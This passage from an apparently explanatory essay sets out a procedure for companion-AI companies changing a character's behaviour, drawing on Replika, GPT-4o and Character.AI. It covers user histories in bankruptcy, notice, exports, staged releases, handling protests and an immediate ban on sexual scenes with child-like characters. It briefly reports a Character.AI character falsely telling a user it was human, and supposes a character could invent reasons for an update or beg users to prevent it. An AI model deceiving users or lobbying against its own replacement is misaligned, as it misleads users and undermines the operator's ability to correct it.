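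If the company deletes the histories, many people will lose the companion they knew, but if it transfers the histories, strangers will acquire some of the most private things those people have ever written. Leaving out minors protects only those Character.AI has identified, so the history of a 15-year-old who had passed as an adult would still be transferred.

It would be fairer to ask each user for permission to transfer their history. The company would transfer the histories of those who agreed, and give everyone else time to download theirs before deleting them. Some people wouldn't see the message and would lose their characters, and a buyer would probably pay less. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, compares the case with 23andMe, a DNA-testing company that also went bankrupt while holding intimate data about its customers. An operator should settle these terms while it is solvent, because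 in bankruptcy its creditors also have an interest in the sale price.

### A procedure for changing a character

The histories of Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI suggest six steps for an operator. Only some of them have much evidence behind them.

| Step | What the operator does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the change is urgent | Acts at once if the present behaviour is doing serious harm | Judgement |
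| Give notice | Announces other changes weeks ahead | Judgement, supported by what happened without notice |
| Say what will differ | Lists what will change and what will stay | Indirect evidence from the Replika research |
| Keep a version or an export | Offers either one if the old behaviour is safe | Users' reports and the companies' own reversals |
| Stage the release | Changes a random group first | A well-established method, little tested on companions |
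| Fix what would reverse it | Writes down the conditions before release | Judgement |

An operator can judge how urgent a change is by asking what would happen to users, or to anyone else, if the old behaviour continued for another month. Saving money is rarely urgent by this test. Luka urgently needed to address children's access to sexual conversations, but it could have taken longer to decide whether adults should have them at all. It could have suspended erotic roleplay for each user until they passed an age check, and given adults notice before making any further changes.

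How much notice to give is largely a guess, because none of the research on Replika or Reddit compared people who had notice with people who didn't. Linden Lab announced Second Life's adult continent about three months before opening it, because businesses had to rebuild there. Companion users have less to rebuild but may want time to save their chat history or say goodbye, so a month seems reasonable. Longer notice also gives them longer to dread the change.

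The company should give the notice itself, outside the roleplay. In November 2026, Phillips asked a Character.AI time traveller whether she was human, and the character said she was. A character like this could also invent a reason for the update or beg the user to prevent it.

A good notice is specific. "From 1 March, your companion will no longer take part in sexual scenes, but its name, memories and style of conversation will stay the same" is much more informative than "an improved experience". Before making such a promise, the company should run its fixed set of test conversations on the old and new versions. If the new version has also become colder in ordinary conversation, the company should either fix this or admit it in the notice.

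The old version is worth keeping only if its behaviour was acceptable. Luka and OpenAI both brought back an old version after protests, which suggests that keeping it was technically possible all along. But an old model keeps its faults, and somebody has to pay to run it, so the operator should set an end date for it from the start.

An export is cheaper, but it can't include the model. When Linden Lab closed the Teen Grid, it promised to store the younger teenagers' belongings, and a stored hat would be unchanged two years later. But a companion's saved instructions and memories may produce a noticeably different character on another model. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed suspected this had happened when they moved their companions.

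For the staged release, the company should choose the first group at random. Character.AI started with its subscribers, which may be good for business but makes the results hard to interpret, because subscribers probably differ from other users. If 0.5 per cent of users normally report distress in a given month, the company would need about 4,700 users on each version to detect a doubling, according to the formula for audits. The comparison would be less reliable if users on the old version read about the change and became upset in advance.

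Finally, the company should write down what would make it reverse the update. It might restore the old version if reports of distress double, or if the new model gives worse answers to people who mention suicide. Staff should agree on these conditions before they see any results, because people who have spent six months on an update will find reasons to keep it.

### When users protest

If a company gives in after a day of angry posts, users learn that angry posts work. OpenAI did so in August 2025, and people who had seen GPT-4o return once had good reason to try again the following February. But a company that never gives in will sometimes hurt people who relied on a character and have no other way to get the company to listen, and no procedure removes this conflict completely.

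It helps to investigate the complaints in a protest rather than count them as votes. If 50 users report that their companions have forgotten their children's names, they have probably found a fault, whereas 5,000 users demanding the old version back mostly show that the change is unpopular, which the operator may have expected. The operator can also make concessions on timing, exports and help with the transition without abandoning its reason for the change.

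If the company announces that it will reverse an update when reports of distress double, some users will report distress to get the old version back. The company can reduce this problem by not telling users which release group they are in and by having trained staff assess a sample of the reports. It should offer immediate help to anyone who mentions suicide, whatever it decides about the update.

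Sometimes the protesters are right. Luka had good grounds for restoring erotic roleplay to adults, though it should have checked their ages first. If it had refused for fear of setting a precedent, its customers would have suffered for its mistake. When a company reverses a change and says only "We heard you," users learn to be louder next time. The company can limit this effect by publishing the evidence that persuaded it, such as user reports showing that the update had damaged memory, which also encourages users to send better reports.

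### A ban that should not wait

Most of this caution doesn't apply when a company finds that a character which looks or behaves like a child is taking part in sexual scenes. The company should stop the scenes immediately, for every user, and explain afterwards.

A notice period would effectively permit people to continue for another month and give them time to copy the character's instructions to a service without the rule. For the same reasons, the company shouldn't offer an export of the character or keep the old version in a menu.

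An exemption for earlier customers would be even harder to defend. With adult roleplay, a company can argue that people paid for something acceptable and should be able to keep it. Here the objection is to the content itself, which doesn't become acceptable because a customer was already producing it. The exemption would also leave the scenes available only to the people who had used them longest.

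A grace period makes sense for some changes, such as Linden Lab's requirement that child avatars have a modesty layer. Residents had about two months to add it because designers had to make the new skins and owners had to get them. The ban on sexual conduct with those avatars stayed in force during that time.

If the company acts at once, it will occasionally block an adult character by mistake, and the character's user may feel both bereaved and insulted. Letting users appeal quickly to a person is a better remedy than delaying every block. The company can also limit the loss by blocking only the sexual scenes and leaving the character's name, memories and ordinary conversation in place while somebody reviews the case.
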